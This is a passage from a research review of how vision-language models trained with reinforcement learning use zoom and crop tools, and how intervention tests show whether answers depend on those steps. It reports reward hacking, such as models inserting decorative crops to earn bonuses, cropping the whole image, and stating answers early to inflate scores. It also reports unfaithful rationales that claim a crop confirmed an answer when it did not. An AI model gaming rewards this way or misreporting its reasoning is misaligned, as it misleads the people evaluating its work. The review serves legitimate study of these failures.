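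Mehrab and colleagues fixed this by requiring the final box to beat a baseline, which is the better of the first box and the result from a separate segmentation model, SAM3. If SAM3 reaches 0.6, the missed first box in the example lowers the total to 1.0, while the good one still gives 1.6. With this change, the first boxes stayed accurate throughout training. The protection fails on images where SAM3 finds nothing, because its score is then zero. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) instead rewards only gains in IoU over the best attempt so far. If the first attempt counts as a gain over zero, the rewards add up to the best IoU reached, so a bad start brings no extra reward.

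Models often stop zooming when they get no bonus for it, as happened in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), where the reward was 80% accuracy and 20% format. The paper says that a bonus might have delayed this, but also notes earlier reports that such bonuses lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing what the developers wanted.

Liu and colleagues give an example of this. They trained the same starting model with different rewards, then tested how useful its crops were by giving GPT-4o only the crops and their coordinates and checking whether it could answer the question. The crops were sufficient for 28.8% of the V* Bench questions when the reward covered only the answer and the format, but for just 7.9% with the curiosity bonus from *Pixel Reasoner*. GPT-4o also judged whether the crops supported the answer the model had given, and that share fell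 from 20.0% to 3.7%. The model trained with the bonus still zoomed an average of 0.99 times per question, almost exactly the one operation that the bonus favours.

Most of these crops could not have supplied the evidence for a correct answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to insert arbitrary crops, ignore them and work out its answers from the text. They expect this to be worst on easy questions, where a crop adds little.

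Sufficiency fell much less on HR-Bench, from 35.2% to 27.0% on the 4K version and from 26.9% to 21.4% on the 8K version. The curiosity bonus also doesn't always lead to a collapse. The released *Pixel Reasoner* model, which was trained with that bonus on other data, scored 41.0% for sufficiency on V* Bench in the same paper.

Rewarding crops for being sufficient created a new loophole. The model began to "zoom in" on the entire photograph, typically twice per question. Such a crop contains the evidence but doesn't show where it is in the photograph. Liu and colleagues had to add a reward term that favours smaller crops.

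Feng and colleagues found another loophole when they tried to measure what a tool call contributes. They asked their model for its answer before and after the call and, in one test version, rewarded the sum of the two scores. The model could raise the first score by writing its conclusion early in its reasoning and repeating it when asked. Accuracy during training rose quickly, then levelled off and ended below that of ordinary GRPO. This reward encouraged saturation because the model scored higher if it settled on an answer before using the tool.

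### Does outcome-only training cause decorative steps?

Wang and colleagues propose a single explanation for decorative zoom calls, which they call the "RL trap". An outcome reward gives the same score to a rollout that read "red" from the crop and one that ignored its crop and guessed "red", so training reinforces the zoom call in both. It also doesn't penalise redundant calls as long as the answer is right. They present this as a hypothesis. They say testing it would require matched training runs that differ only in the reward, which they leave to future work.

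When they sorted the V* Bench rollouts of four models by how the tool was used, the results didn't fit the hypothesis particularly well. DeepEyes, whose training included a bonus for zooming, had the largest share of rollouts in which the model was already saturated or no crop helped, at 73%. Mini-o3, which learned from an outcome reward alone, had the smallest share, at 35%. The models differ in too many other ways for this to refute the hypothesis, but it suggests that bonuses for zooming may be at least as much to blame as outcome-only rewards.

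Soon afterwards, Peng and colleagues did the kind of matched runs that Wang and colleagues had asked for. Each run started from the same model, which had learned to zoom by imitating worked examples, and used the same questions and training budget. They counted a zoom call as spurious if the model didn't need the crop or didn't use it. Before reinforcement learning, 88.2% of the calls on V* Bench were spurious. Outcome-only GRPO cut calls per question from 2.68 to 1.84, but 82.1% of those calls were still spurious. With CounterCredit, the model made about as many calls, 1.78 per question, but only 31.4% were spurious.

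In this experiment, the model was already making spurious calls when reinforcement learning began, and outcome-only training did little to correct the habit. This supports the part of the hypothesis that an outcome reward doesn't distinguish useful calls from useless ones, but not the stronger claim that the reward causes the useless ones.

The spurious rate somewhat favors CounterCredit, because CounterCredit's reward uses the same two tests. The rate also counts crops that the model used but didn't need, which are not decorative. However, a separate accuracy test supports the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues stopped each rollout at its first zoom call and had the model answer after seeing either the real crop or a random patch of the photograph. Compared with the random patch, the real crop raised accuracy by less than 2 points after outcome-only training and by 11 points after training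 with CounterCredit.

The CounterCredit model was also more accurate overall, with 89.5% on V* Bench against 80.1%. Greater reliance on crops went with higher accuracy here, as it does for model P when objects are tiny. Yet outcome-only training, with the same starting point and budget, did not produce a model that relied on its crops. A model may not learn to rely on its crops, even when doing so would eventually improve its results, if the reward provides too little guidance toward that behavior.

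## Tests of whether the answer depends on the step

Researchers test whether an answer depends on a step by changing the step and seeing what happens to the answer. Watching the model work isn't enough. If a model zooms on half of its questions and gets fewer of those right than the rest, the crops may have misled it, or it may zoom mainly on hard questions. An intervention avoids this problem because the experimenter, not the model, decides what the step will be.

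The basic quantity is the average treatment effect (ATE), which is the average change in an outcome *Y* when the experimenter switches some factor *X* from *x* to *x*′:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = E[Y \mid do(X = x')] - E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$$

The notation *do*(*X* = *x*) means that the experimenter sets *X* to *x*. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average treatment effect (ATE) is the difference in accuracy between two settings of *X*. *X* can be whether the zoom tool is available, the pixels in part of the photograph, the crop the tool returns, or the words the model has written so far.

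### Suppressing the step

The simplest test is to remove the step. Wang and colleagues ran six models with and without their zoom tools, keeping the weights, photographs, questions and sampling settings the same. In the runs without tools, the instructions did not mention a tool, and the program treated any attempted call as plain text. For a model that only writes boxes, the equivalent would be to ask for an answer without a box.

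Removing the tool can lower accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 91.1% on V* Bench with the tool and 84.2% without it. The drop may not come from losing what the crops showed, because removing the tool also removes the reasoning around each call, and a model trained to zoom may do worse under unfamiliar instructions. If accuracy stays the same, the tool gave no net benefit, but the model may still have used its crops when it had them.

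A net effect of zero can also hide many changes in both directions, so Liu and colleagues, in their own interventions, count answers that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. Suppose an intervention changes 60 out of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, although 115 answers changed. Some answers will change between any two runs if the model samples its tokens at random, so Liu and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token.

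### Masking the boxed region

Another test hides part of the photograph. In *H-GRPO*, Peh, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split a question into smaller ones and give an answer and a box for each. They then masked the pixels inside the model's own boxes and ran the model again from the start. Accuracy on CV-Bench, one of their three tests of spatial reasoning, fell from 69.8% to 49.5%.

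This shows that the boxed regions contained information the model needed, but not that the model reached its answers through the boxes. Model Q from the previous section boxes the bucket but reads its colour from the full photograph. If someone paints over the bucket, Q can no longer read the colour, and its accuracy falls just as it does for model P, which reads the colour from its crop. Both models get the colour from the photograph, so masking it there removes the information whether or not the model uses the step. Peh and colleagues conclude that the boxes are "not merely spatial annotations accompanying the reasoning output", but Q's boxes are merely annotations and would pass the same test.

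A null result is more informative. If the model still answers "red" with the same confidence after the bucket is masked, the answer did not come from those pixels. However, the experimenter must be sure that the mask covered the evidence. *VisualFLIP* (2026) describes puzzles whose answer depends on a visible rule, such as a mirror axis or a key for sorting symbols. In these puzzles, masking a single object leaves the rule visible.

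Hiding any part of a picture lowers accuracy somewhat, so the test needs a control. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masked the regions its model attended to most in V* Bench photographs, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it to 77.7%, so about 41 of the 47 lost points were specific to the chosen regions.

Boxes vary in size, and a large mask hides more than a small one, so a random control for a box should have the same area. *Evidence-RL* (2026) builds this into its measure. For a region Ω, it computes how much the log-probability of the model's answer *y* falls when the region is hidden:

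$$s(\Omega) = \log P(y \mid I, q) - \log P(y \mid I_{\setminus \Omega}, q)$$

Here *I* is the image, *q* the question and *I*∖Ω the image without the region. If hiding the bucket lowers the probability of "red" from 0.90 to 0.30, *s* is 1.10. If hiding an equally large patch of water lowers it to 0.85, *s* is 0.06. The method repeats the second measurement for several control regions of matching area and combines the results:

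$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{\text{evidence}}) - \mathrm{mean}(s_{\text{control}})}{\mathrm{std}(s_{\text{control}}) + \epsilon}\right)$$

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, *m* measures how clearly the evidence region stands out from the controls, not how strongly the answer depends on that region. If the controls hardly change the probability, a fall from 0.90 to 0.87 for the evidence region can give a score close to 1.

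*Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair et al., 2025) uses masking to test the rationale as well as the answer. In its method, contrastive region masking, the model reasons about the original image and then about a copy with an annotated region hidden. A program compares the two rationales step by step to find steps that changed, vanished or mention things that are no longer visible. It uses a language model for comparing sentences to measure similarity to the original, and counts a step as disrupted if the score is below 0.80. The threshold for the final answer is 0.90.

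Masking part of an image could in principle show which sentences in a model's reasoning depend on that part, but the comparison also picks up changes that have little to do with the evidence. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested four models on images from VisArgs, a dataset with annotated regions. For Gemini-1.5-Flash, at least one step changed in 79.08% of cases when they masked the annotated region and in 79.02% when they masked a random region elsewhere. The final answer distinguished the two conditions better. It changed in 58.8% of cases with the annotated region masked and in 26.7%, nearly half as often, with a random region masked.

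Masks can also add something to the image. One advertisement in the study shows a boy on a sofa in a forest, looking at a panda with a laptop. When a black rectangle replaced the panda, the model mistook the rectangle for a television and concluded that the boy was watching it. A random control measures the damage a black rectangle does anywhere in an image, but not the effect of its looking like a television when it is in front of a sofa.

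*Evidence-RL* tries to avoid such artefacts by intervening inside the model. After the encoder has turned the image into tokens, it replaces the region's tokens with the average of the surrounding tokens. This removes what was specific to the region without putting a new object there. But it still tests whether the region matters, because it removes the bucket for both P and Q.

### Swapping the crop

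To separate P from Q, the experimenter has to change what the zoom tool returns without changing the photograph. Wang and colleagues replaced each requested crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the photograph, and in other runs with coloured noise or a black image. Liu and colleagues shifted and rescaled the model's box until its IoU with the original was below 0.1, then returned the crop from the new box. They also tried noise, and crops with only the relevant object masked. Model Q should give the same answers in all these tests, because it never used its crops.

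The choice of replacement image affects the result. With random crops, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V* Bench fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, but with black images it fell only to 61.8%. In one example, the model treated the black image as a technical fault and worked out the material of a glove from the original photograph instead. An unchanged answer after an obviously broken crop doesn't show that the model would have ignored a normal one, because it may have fallen back on the original image.

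A convincing crop of a green bucket would be a more revealing replacement. The model should then answer "green", or at least give that answer more probability, if it uses the crop, but still answer "red" if it relies on the photograph. General confusion should not make "green" in particular more likely.

The experimenter also has to decide what to do with the text that follows the crop. After seeing the bucket up close, a model typically writes something like "The bucket is red" and then answers. Liu and colleagues kept the recorded text, replaced the crops, and had the model produce only a new final answer. This measures the crop's direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through later text. If the model has already written down the colour, it can read "red" from the text even if the replacement crop shows a seagull, so the direct effect will be close to zero although the colour came from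 the original crop.

Wang and colleagues considered replaying recorded rollouts in this way but decided against it because the old text leaks information from the real crops. The small effects that Liu and colleagues measured for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner could therefore mean either that the models ignored their crops or that they described the crops in text and then answered from that text.

Letting the model continue after the swap measures the total effect, which includes everything the crop changes in later sentences and later zoom calls. Wang and colleagues swapped every crop in a rollout this way, so the model never received the real crops and nothing could leak from them. But the total effect also includes the model's reactions to the wrong picture. Qwen3-VL-8B often detected that a crop didn't match its request and tried again. Its average number of calls rose from 1.1 to 6.5 per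 question, and 59% of its rollouts reached the limit of twelve calls. Rollouts that went past the limit without an answer counted as wrong.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment to find out how much of the loss came from missing answers. This time, when the model reached the limit, they told it to answer without further calls. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, so missing answers accounted for about 43 of the 61 points lost. The remaining 18 points are consistent with a loss of useful evidence, but a long history of irrelevant pictures could also confuse a model.

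If the crop is replaced while the later text stays fixed, a fall in accuracy shows that the answer drew on the crop directly, but a null result means little. If the model instead continues freely after the replacement and its answers don't change, the content of the crop probably had no influence, provided that the replacement looked normal and the model wasn't already certain. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret in this second version because confusion may cause part of it.

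### Visual Evidence Gain

Wang and colleagues also developed a measure for a single crop, based on a quantity called the natural indirect effect. Suppose *X* affects *Y* both directly and through a third variable *M*, the mediator. The natural indirect effect covers only the part that goes through *M*:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[Y \mid do(X = x, M = M(x'))] - E[Y \mid do(X = x, M = M(x))]$$

*M*(*x*) is the value that *M* takes when *X* is *x*. The formula leaves *X* unchanged but gives *M* the value it would have had under *x*′. Here *X* is the zoom call and *M* is the returned crop. The call still targets the bucket, but the tool returns the crop it would have returned for a call targeting the seagull.

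The outcome is the margin *g* by which the correct option leads the most likely wrong one, the same measure that Wang and colleagues use for saturation. It ranges from −1 to 1. To read it, they stop the model, insert the marker that opens its answer, and look up the probabilities of the option letters. They do this before the call, after the real crop, and after an irrelevant crop of the same shape, averaging over three irrelevant crops. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two improvements:

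$$\mathrm{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{irrelevant}} - g_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the margin is 0.20 before the call, 0.75 after the real crop and 0.50 after an irrelevant one. The margin rises by 0.55 with the real crop and by 0.30 with the irrelevant one, so 0.25 of the rise is due to what the real crop showed and 0.30 to the call itself. Comparing the margin only before and after the real crop would therefore overstate the contribution of its content by more than a factor of two. The overstatement can be larger in practice. For DeepEyes on V* Bench, the margin rose by an average of 0.41 after real crops and 0.36 after irrelevant ones, a difference of only 0.05.

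Calling the tool includes writing the coordinates of a box. In the example, some of the 0.30 may be unfounded confidence, but the coordinates may also have directed the model to the right part of the full photograph. If VEG is zero, the pixels in the crop made no difference, but writing the coordinates may have. VEG also measures only the model's immediate preference. If a crop of the harbour wall would have led the model to zoom in on the stall next, VEG doesn't include that benefit.

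If the model is saturated, a VEG near zero shows that it didn't need this crop, but doesn't show what it would do with a harder question. For Qwen3-VL-8B, VEG averaged 0.20 over all calls, about zero for saturated calls and 0.55 for the rest. The low overall average came from the model zooming unnecessarily, not from it ignoring crops that could help.

Measuring VEG requires access to the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't compute it for closed models such as OpenAI's o3. They also can't swap the crops in those models.

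The table below gives the expected results for four imaginary models that all box the bucket, receive a crop and answer "red". These results are expected if no model is saturated or has a fallback, and if suppressing the zoom call also removes the written coordinates.

| Source of the answer | Zoom suppressed | Bucket masked in photograph | Crop swapped, later text kept | Crop swapped, model continues |
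|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crop itself | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| A sentence the model wrote about the crop | worse | worse | no change | worse |
| The full photograph, found with the help of the written box | worse | worse | no change | no change |
| The full photograph alone | no change | worse | no change | no change |

Each model produces a different pattern of results, so the tests together can identify the route. Masking the photograph doesn't help, because it gives the same result for all four models.

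### Editing what the model wrote

The third model in the table depends on its box but not on its crop. Changing the coordinates detects this more directly. The experimenter moves the written box from the bucket to the seagull, leaves the photograph as it is, and lets the model continue. Wang and colleagues suggest shifted or random boxes of this kind for tools that locate objects. If the tool also returns a crop, the test should keep the original crop so that only the box changes.

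If moving the written box changes the answer or makes "red" less likely, the answer depends on the box. If nothing changes, the model may not be using the box at all, or it may have ignored these coordinates because they don't fit the bucket. A small shift is harder to detect than a large one, but it may leave the bucket inside the box. Testing several distances would show whether the answer gets less certain as the box moves away.

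Another test is to edit the sentences in a model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert one mistake, for example by changing "red" to "green" wherever the reasoning described the bucket. The false value had to be one of the wrong answer options, and everything else, including the crops, stayed the same. If accuracy falls, the final answer follows the text. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model might have rejected the false value after checking it against the photograph, so the result is weak evidence about how it used the original sentence.

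Liu and colleagues found that such edits changed accuracy much more than crop swaps did, and took this as a sign that the models largely ignored their crops. But the edits are a stronger intervention, because the edited sentence states a wrong answer, while a crop from the wrong place only fails to show the right one. The crop of a green bucket would be a fairer comparison. A model that follows its own sentences may also have based them on the crop, as the second model in the table does.

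### Judging the crop and comparing rationale with answer

The remaining two tests leave the rollout unchanged. The first is the sufficiency test that Liu and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, in which a judge model tries to answer the question from the crops alone and may reply "I don't know". If it answers correctly, the crop probably contains the evidence, but the model that made the crop may have ignored it. If it can't answer and the original model was right, that model probably got at least some of its information elsewhere. The crop may still have helped, because a bucket cut in half by its edge might be useless to the judge but useful to a model that can also see the full photograph.

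The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose that 20% of crops are sufficient and the judge answers correctly for 90% of them. If it declines to answer for the insufficient crops, the measured sufficiency is 18%. If it guesses among four options for those crops, it gets a quarter of them right, and the figure rises to 38%. Liu and colleagues repeated each judgment several times and compared the judge's decisions with human labels. They also tried other judge models and prompts, and the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. Repetition helps with random errors, but not with consistent ones, such as missing small objects or guessing the usual colour.

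The second test checks consistency by using a program or a judge model to compare the rationale's conclusion with the final answer. A mismatch is good evidence that the answer didn't follow from the rationale, unless the judge misread one of them, but a match proves little. If the final answer appears in the model's output before the crop arrives, the answer didn't originate from the crop, though the model could still have used the crop to check it.

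### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these tests can show what the step reward did if they are applied only to a single finished model. If the model's answers don't depend on the boxes, the reward may have caused this, or it may have been true before training. Measuring the reward's effect requires at least two training runs that start from the same model and use the same questions, answer reward and amount of training, with only one run also rewarding the step. The experimenter then applies the same intervention to both trained models.

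Several studies used parts of this design. Peh and colleagues trained their model with and without a reward for box overlap, but the masking experiment they report used a third version, trained in two stages, and it masked the photograph. Liu and colleagues compared how sufficient the crops were in matched runs with and without a curiosity bonus, but they swapped crops only in other models. Peng and colleagues swapped crops in matched runs, but they compared outcome-only training with a reward for needing and using the crop, not with a bonus for zooming or a reward for accurate boxes.

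For a model that zooms, the best intervention would probably be to mask the bucket inside the returned crop and leave the photograph untouched. This blocks the route through the crop and no other. The control is to mask a random patch of equal area elsewhere in the same crop. In both conditions the model should continue freely after the crop, with a forced answer if it runs out of calls. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

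| Training | Crop intact | Bucket masked in crop | Random patch masked in crop | Loss due to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With step reward | 90% | 84% | 89% | 5 points |
| Without step reward | 87% | 72% | 86% | 14 points |

The last column is the accuracy with a random patch masked minus the accuracy with the bucket masked. In this example, the step reward made the model 3 points more accurate but reduced its dependence on the evidence in the crop by 9 points. If the two rows were swapped, the reward would have made the answer depend more on the steps. For a model that only writes boxes, the experimenter would move the box to a random location, keeping its size the same, in both models.

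A model that gets no reward for zooming may stop doing it, which leaves no crop to change, so the instructions in the final test should require both models to zoom once. The rewarded model may also depend less on its crops because it has become better at reading the full photograph. Measuring each model's margin before the call would help to distinguish this from ignoring crops it needs. The differences also have to be larger than chance variation. When Wang and colleagues repeated their random-crop experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B with different random seeds, accuracy was 30.4%, 36.1% and 28.8%. Training runs vary as well, so each reward would need several runs.

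A third training run could show whether any benefit of the reward comes from pointing at the evidence. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes such a control for a reward based on the model's attention. The control replaces the true foreground of each image with random patches of the same total area, and uses the same patches for every rollout on that image. A reward for drawing boxes could use the same control. If a model that learned to box random patches of the harbour answered as accurately as one that learned to box the bucket, the gain in accuracy would not be due to finding the bucket.

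## Evidence from models rewarded for zooming in

Most of the attention has gone to two open models, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. During training, DeepEyes received a bonus for zooming when its answer was right, and Pixel Reasoner received the curiosity bonus. Several research groups have replaced the crops in these models' rollouts to see whether the answers change. DeepEyes's answers hardly change. Wrong crops strongly affect some other models, though only part of that effect comes from missing evidence.

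### Replacing the crops but keeping the text

Liu and colleagues replaced the crops in recorded rollouts with random noise, left the model's earlier text unchanged, and had the model answer again. In a separate test, they kept the crops and inserted one mistake into the text. The table shows accuracy in each condition.

| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | Noise instead of crops | Mistake in text |
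|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | 89.0% | 88.5% | 75.9% |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | 76.3% | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | 70.8% | 71.3% | 61.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner, V* Bench | 87.4% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | 76.1% | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | 73.7% | 73.0% | 70.6% |

On V* Bench, the noise lowered DeepEyes's score by one question and raised Pixel Reasoner's by one. There is little sign that larger gains and losses cancelled out. On the 115 questions about an object's colour or material, the reported significance test implies that DeepEyes lost two right answers and gained none. The mistakes in the text lowered DeepEyes's score by 25 questions and Pixel Reasoner's by 15, though they are a stronger intervention than the noise.

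Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the crops. On V* Bench, DeepEyes's crops were sufficient to answer 59.4% of the questions and supported the model's answer in 50.0% of cases. For Pixel Reasoner, the figures were 41.0% and 26.2%. Both models did worse on the 8K version of HR-Bench, where their crops supported the answer less than a quarter of the time.

DeepEyes's average combines very different results for two kinds of question. Its crops were sufficient for 85.4% of the questions about colour or material but only 19.4% of those about the relative position of two objects. The crops cover 0.7% of the photograph on average, which is enough for one small object but rarely for two. The model still got 87% of the position questions right, so it must usually have taken at least some of the information from the full photograph. The colour and material questions are more revealing because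 replacing their crops with noise changed almost nothing, even though most of those crops contained the answer.

DeepEyes may still have answered from what it wrote after seeing the real crops, because that text stayed in place.

### Letting the model react to the wrong crops

Wang and colleagues closed this gap in August 2026 by letting the models write new text after each replaced crop. They tested six models on V* Bench, the two versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite. Five call a zoom tool directly, and the sixth, Thyme, crops by writing Python code. The table shows the results on V* Bench. The last column gives the average number of zoom calls per question, first with real crops and then with random ones.

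| Model | With tool | Without tool | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 81.2% | 82.7% | – | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% | – | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% | 36.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 82.0% | 38.2% | 69.6% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 1.1 → 6.5 |

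DeepEyes gained nothing from its tool on any of the five benchmarks, and random crops changed its accuracy by at most 1.6 points. In one example, DeepEyes had to identify what a glove was made of. It wrote that rubber is a common material for food preparation gloves and that it would zoom in to confirm this. The tool returned noise, but the model then described the glove as blue, with a smooth and pliable texture, and answered "rubber". The blue was visible in the full photograph, but the model presented the description as if the crop had confirmed it.

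This example seems to be typical. In a similar test on V* Bench, Hou, Xu and colleagues (*CodeV*, 2025) also recorded whether the model's reasoning changed. When they replaced DeepEyes's crops with random ones, the reasoning changed for only 5.2% of the questions, and the answer changed for 5.2%. The model's notes about the crop hardly depend on the crop either, so the explanation that it answers from those notes doesn't work. The model also does equally well without the tool, which suggests that it doesn't need to write the box coordinates to find the object. Together, these results suggest that most of its answers come from the full photograph.

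Thyme's results look similar but are much less informative, because it makes only about one call for every ten questions, so replacing its crops can't change much. Hou and colleagues noticed that Thyme often reasons as if it had a cropped image when it never ran the code to make one. A reader of such a rationale would believe that the model had zoomed in. Crop-swapping can't detect this because there is no crop to swap.

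### Why the studies differ on Pixel Reasoner

In the recorded rollouts, noise changed Pixel Reasoner's accuracy by less than one point on each benchmark. In Wang and colleagues' runs, random crops lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points on V* Bench, 3.2 on HR-Bench 4K and 2.1 on HR-Bench 8K. Random crops also lowered it by 3.6 points on VisualProbe and 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, two benchmarks that Liu and colleagues didn't use.

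The most likely explanation is that Pixel Reasoner bases its answers on its notes about the crops, which stayed the same in the recorded rollouts. Hou and colleagues' results give this some support. Random crops changed Pixel Reasoner's reasoning for 28.3% of the V* questions, far more than for DeepEyes, but changed only 1.0% of its answers. The type of replacement probably matters less, because noise also lowered accuracy by 2.6 points when Wang and colleagues let the model continue. Chance may explain some of the difference on V* Bench, where 2.1 points is four questions.

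Pixel Reasoner scored 64.4% on MME-RealWorld-Lite with real crops, 54.4% without the tool and 49.3% with random crops. The loss of about 15 points from real to random crops is too large to put down to chance. About 10 of those points match what the tool normally adds, and the other 5 suggest that irrelevant crops misled the model. The model was using what the crops showed, so it would be wrong to say that it ignores them in general.

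### When wrong crops use up the budget

Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models appear to depend heavily on their crops, since random crops lowered their V* Bench scores by 48 to 64 points. But Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, like Qwen3-VL-8B, often kept retrying until they ran out of calls (in 84.8% and 50.3% of rollouts, respectively), which left many questions unanswered.

Forcing an answer restored most of the loss for both Qwen3-VL models, but Mini-o3 recovered only 13 of its 64 points. What remains still isn't a clean measure of the evidence in the crops. The scores without the tool help here, because they show roughly what each model can do from the full photograph. If random crops merely withheld evidence, Qwen3-VL-8B could fall back on the photograph and score about 84%, a loss of 7 points. It actually scored 73.0%, a loss of 18, so a series of irrelevant pictures seems to have done further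 damage. (The comparison is rough, because the runs without the tool also used different instructions.)

Mini-o3 is the extreme case. It scored 82.3% with no tool but only 36.6%, about as well as random guessing, when forced to answer after a series of random crops. Its answers clearly depend on what the tool returns, but the size of the drop reflects how much a broken tool hurts its accuracy more than how much it normally relies on a working one.

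### Sorting the rollouts

Visual Evidence Gain avoids these long histories because it swaps only one crop at a time. The gain was within 0.01 of zero for 81% of DeepEyes's zoom calls, but for only 29% of Mini-o3's. Mini-o3's average gain still fell from 0.10 for the first call to 0.07 for the second, 0.03 for the third and 0.01 after that.

Crops can also push a model toward a wrong answer. In rollouts that ended in a wrong answer, Qwen3-VL-8B had an average gain of −0.20, which means its real crops moved it away from the correct option compared with irrelevant ones. DeepEyes had an average gain of −0.01, so its crops did almost nothing to cause its mistakes.

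Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort each rollout into one of four groups. "No call" is self-explanatory. A rollout counts as "calling without looking" if the model was saturated before its first zoom, or if no crop had a gain of at least 0.01. Of the remaining rollouts, those in which the model kept zooming after becoming saturated, or reached the call limit, count as "looking without planning". The rest are "calibrated". The results on V* Bench were:

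| Group | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 7.9% | 45.0% | 20.9% | 24.1% |
| Calling without looking | 72.8% | 34.6% | 70.7% | 58.6% |
| Looking without planning | 0.0% | 9.9% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| No call | 19.4% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 13.1% |

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of "calling without looking", but the label fits DeepEyes much better. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's rollouts in this group are there because the model was already nearly certain. It didn't need those crops, but it does look at its crops, since it responds when they are wrong. The group also includes rollouts in which the model looked but every crop pushed it towards a wrong answer, because only gains towards the correct answer count. The 70.7% is therefore best read as the share of rollouts in which zooming didn't help, not as the share of decorative steps.

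Calibrated rollouts account for most of the accuracy the models gain from their tools. Qwen3-VL-8B gains 6.9 points on V* Bench, with calibrated rollouts contributing 7.6 points and the other groups together subtracting slightly less than one. For Mini-o3, calibrated rollouts contribute 3.3 of the 5.5 points gained. Some of this follows from the sorting, since a rollout counts as calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model towards the correct answer. Even so, a fifth of the rollouts can produce a respectable average gain while most of the others show a crop that added nothing.

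### How often the crop shows the object

In a simpler test, Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o each crop together with the question and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object that the question mentioned. A rollout passed if at least one of its crops did. Among rollouts that answered V* questions correctly, 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's passed, and the rest reached the correct answer without such a crop.

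The next table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly and for which a crop showed a relevant object. Hou and colleagues trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for useful crops.

| Model | V* accuracy | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 20.1% | 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
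| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% |

DeepEyes and CodeV have the same accuracy on V* Bench, but CodeV uses relevant crops to reach it much more often, a difference that their answers alone don't show.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that DeepEyes's crops were sufficient for 25.8% of the HR-Bench 8K questions. A sufficient crop should nearly always show at least one relevant object, so the 6.7% in the table seems too low, even for a share that counts only correct answers. Both groups used GPT-4o as the judge, and it may have guessed some answers in one study or missed small objects in the other.

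Hou and colleagues call a rollout faithful if it passes their test, which measures whether the crops are relevant rather than whether the model uses them. Their crop replacements come closer to measuring use. Random crops changed CodeV's reasoning for 82.7% of the V* questions and its actions for 44.5%, for example by leading it to crop again, but changed only 8.9% of its answers. The model evidently takes in what its crops show, but when they are useless it usually finds the same answer another way, often by reasoning in text alone. Hou and colleagues' conclusion that CodeV "genuinely relies on tool outputs" fairly describes its reasoning, but for most V* questions its final answer doesn't need them.

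### Questions that can't be answered without a crop

Perhaps the usual benchmarks are too easy to show whether a model can use its crops. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that writes code, on photographs, text recognition, charts and mathematics. They compared each model with two alternatives that had no tools: the same model told not to write code, and a separate model trained to reason only in text. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These figures are a little higher than they would be with a single alternative, because either one could get the answer right.

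When DeepEyesV2 called a tool on the photograph benchmarks, the call usually made no difference to whether its answer was right. The model was right both with and without tools on 59.1% of the questions where it called one, and wrong both times on 24.8%. Tool use corrected a wrong answer on 9.0% of these questions and made a right answer wrong on 7.2%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, built a test for which a glance at the photograph isn't enough. It has 300 questions about crowded street scenes, shelves, documents and maps. In 99% of them the target takes up no more than 1% of the picture. They also included closed models, which the other audits didn't. Outsiders can't change the crops that a closed model makes with its developer's built-in tools, but they can give it a crop tool of their own and control what that tool returns. Chen and colleagues made theirs return black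 images. Three of their nine models show the range of results:

| Model | VisualNeedle, no tool | VisualNeedle, black crops | VisualNeedle, real crops | V*, black crops | V*, real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% | 84.3% | 97.4% |
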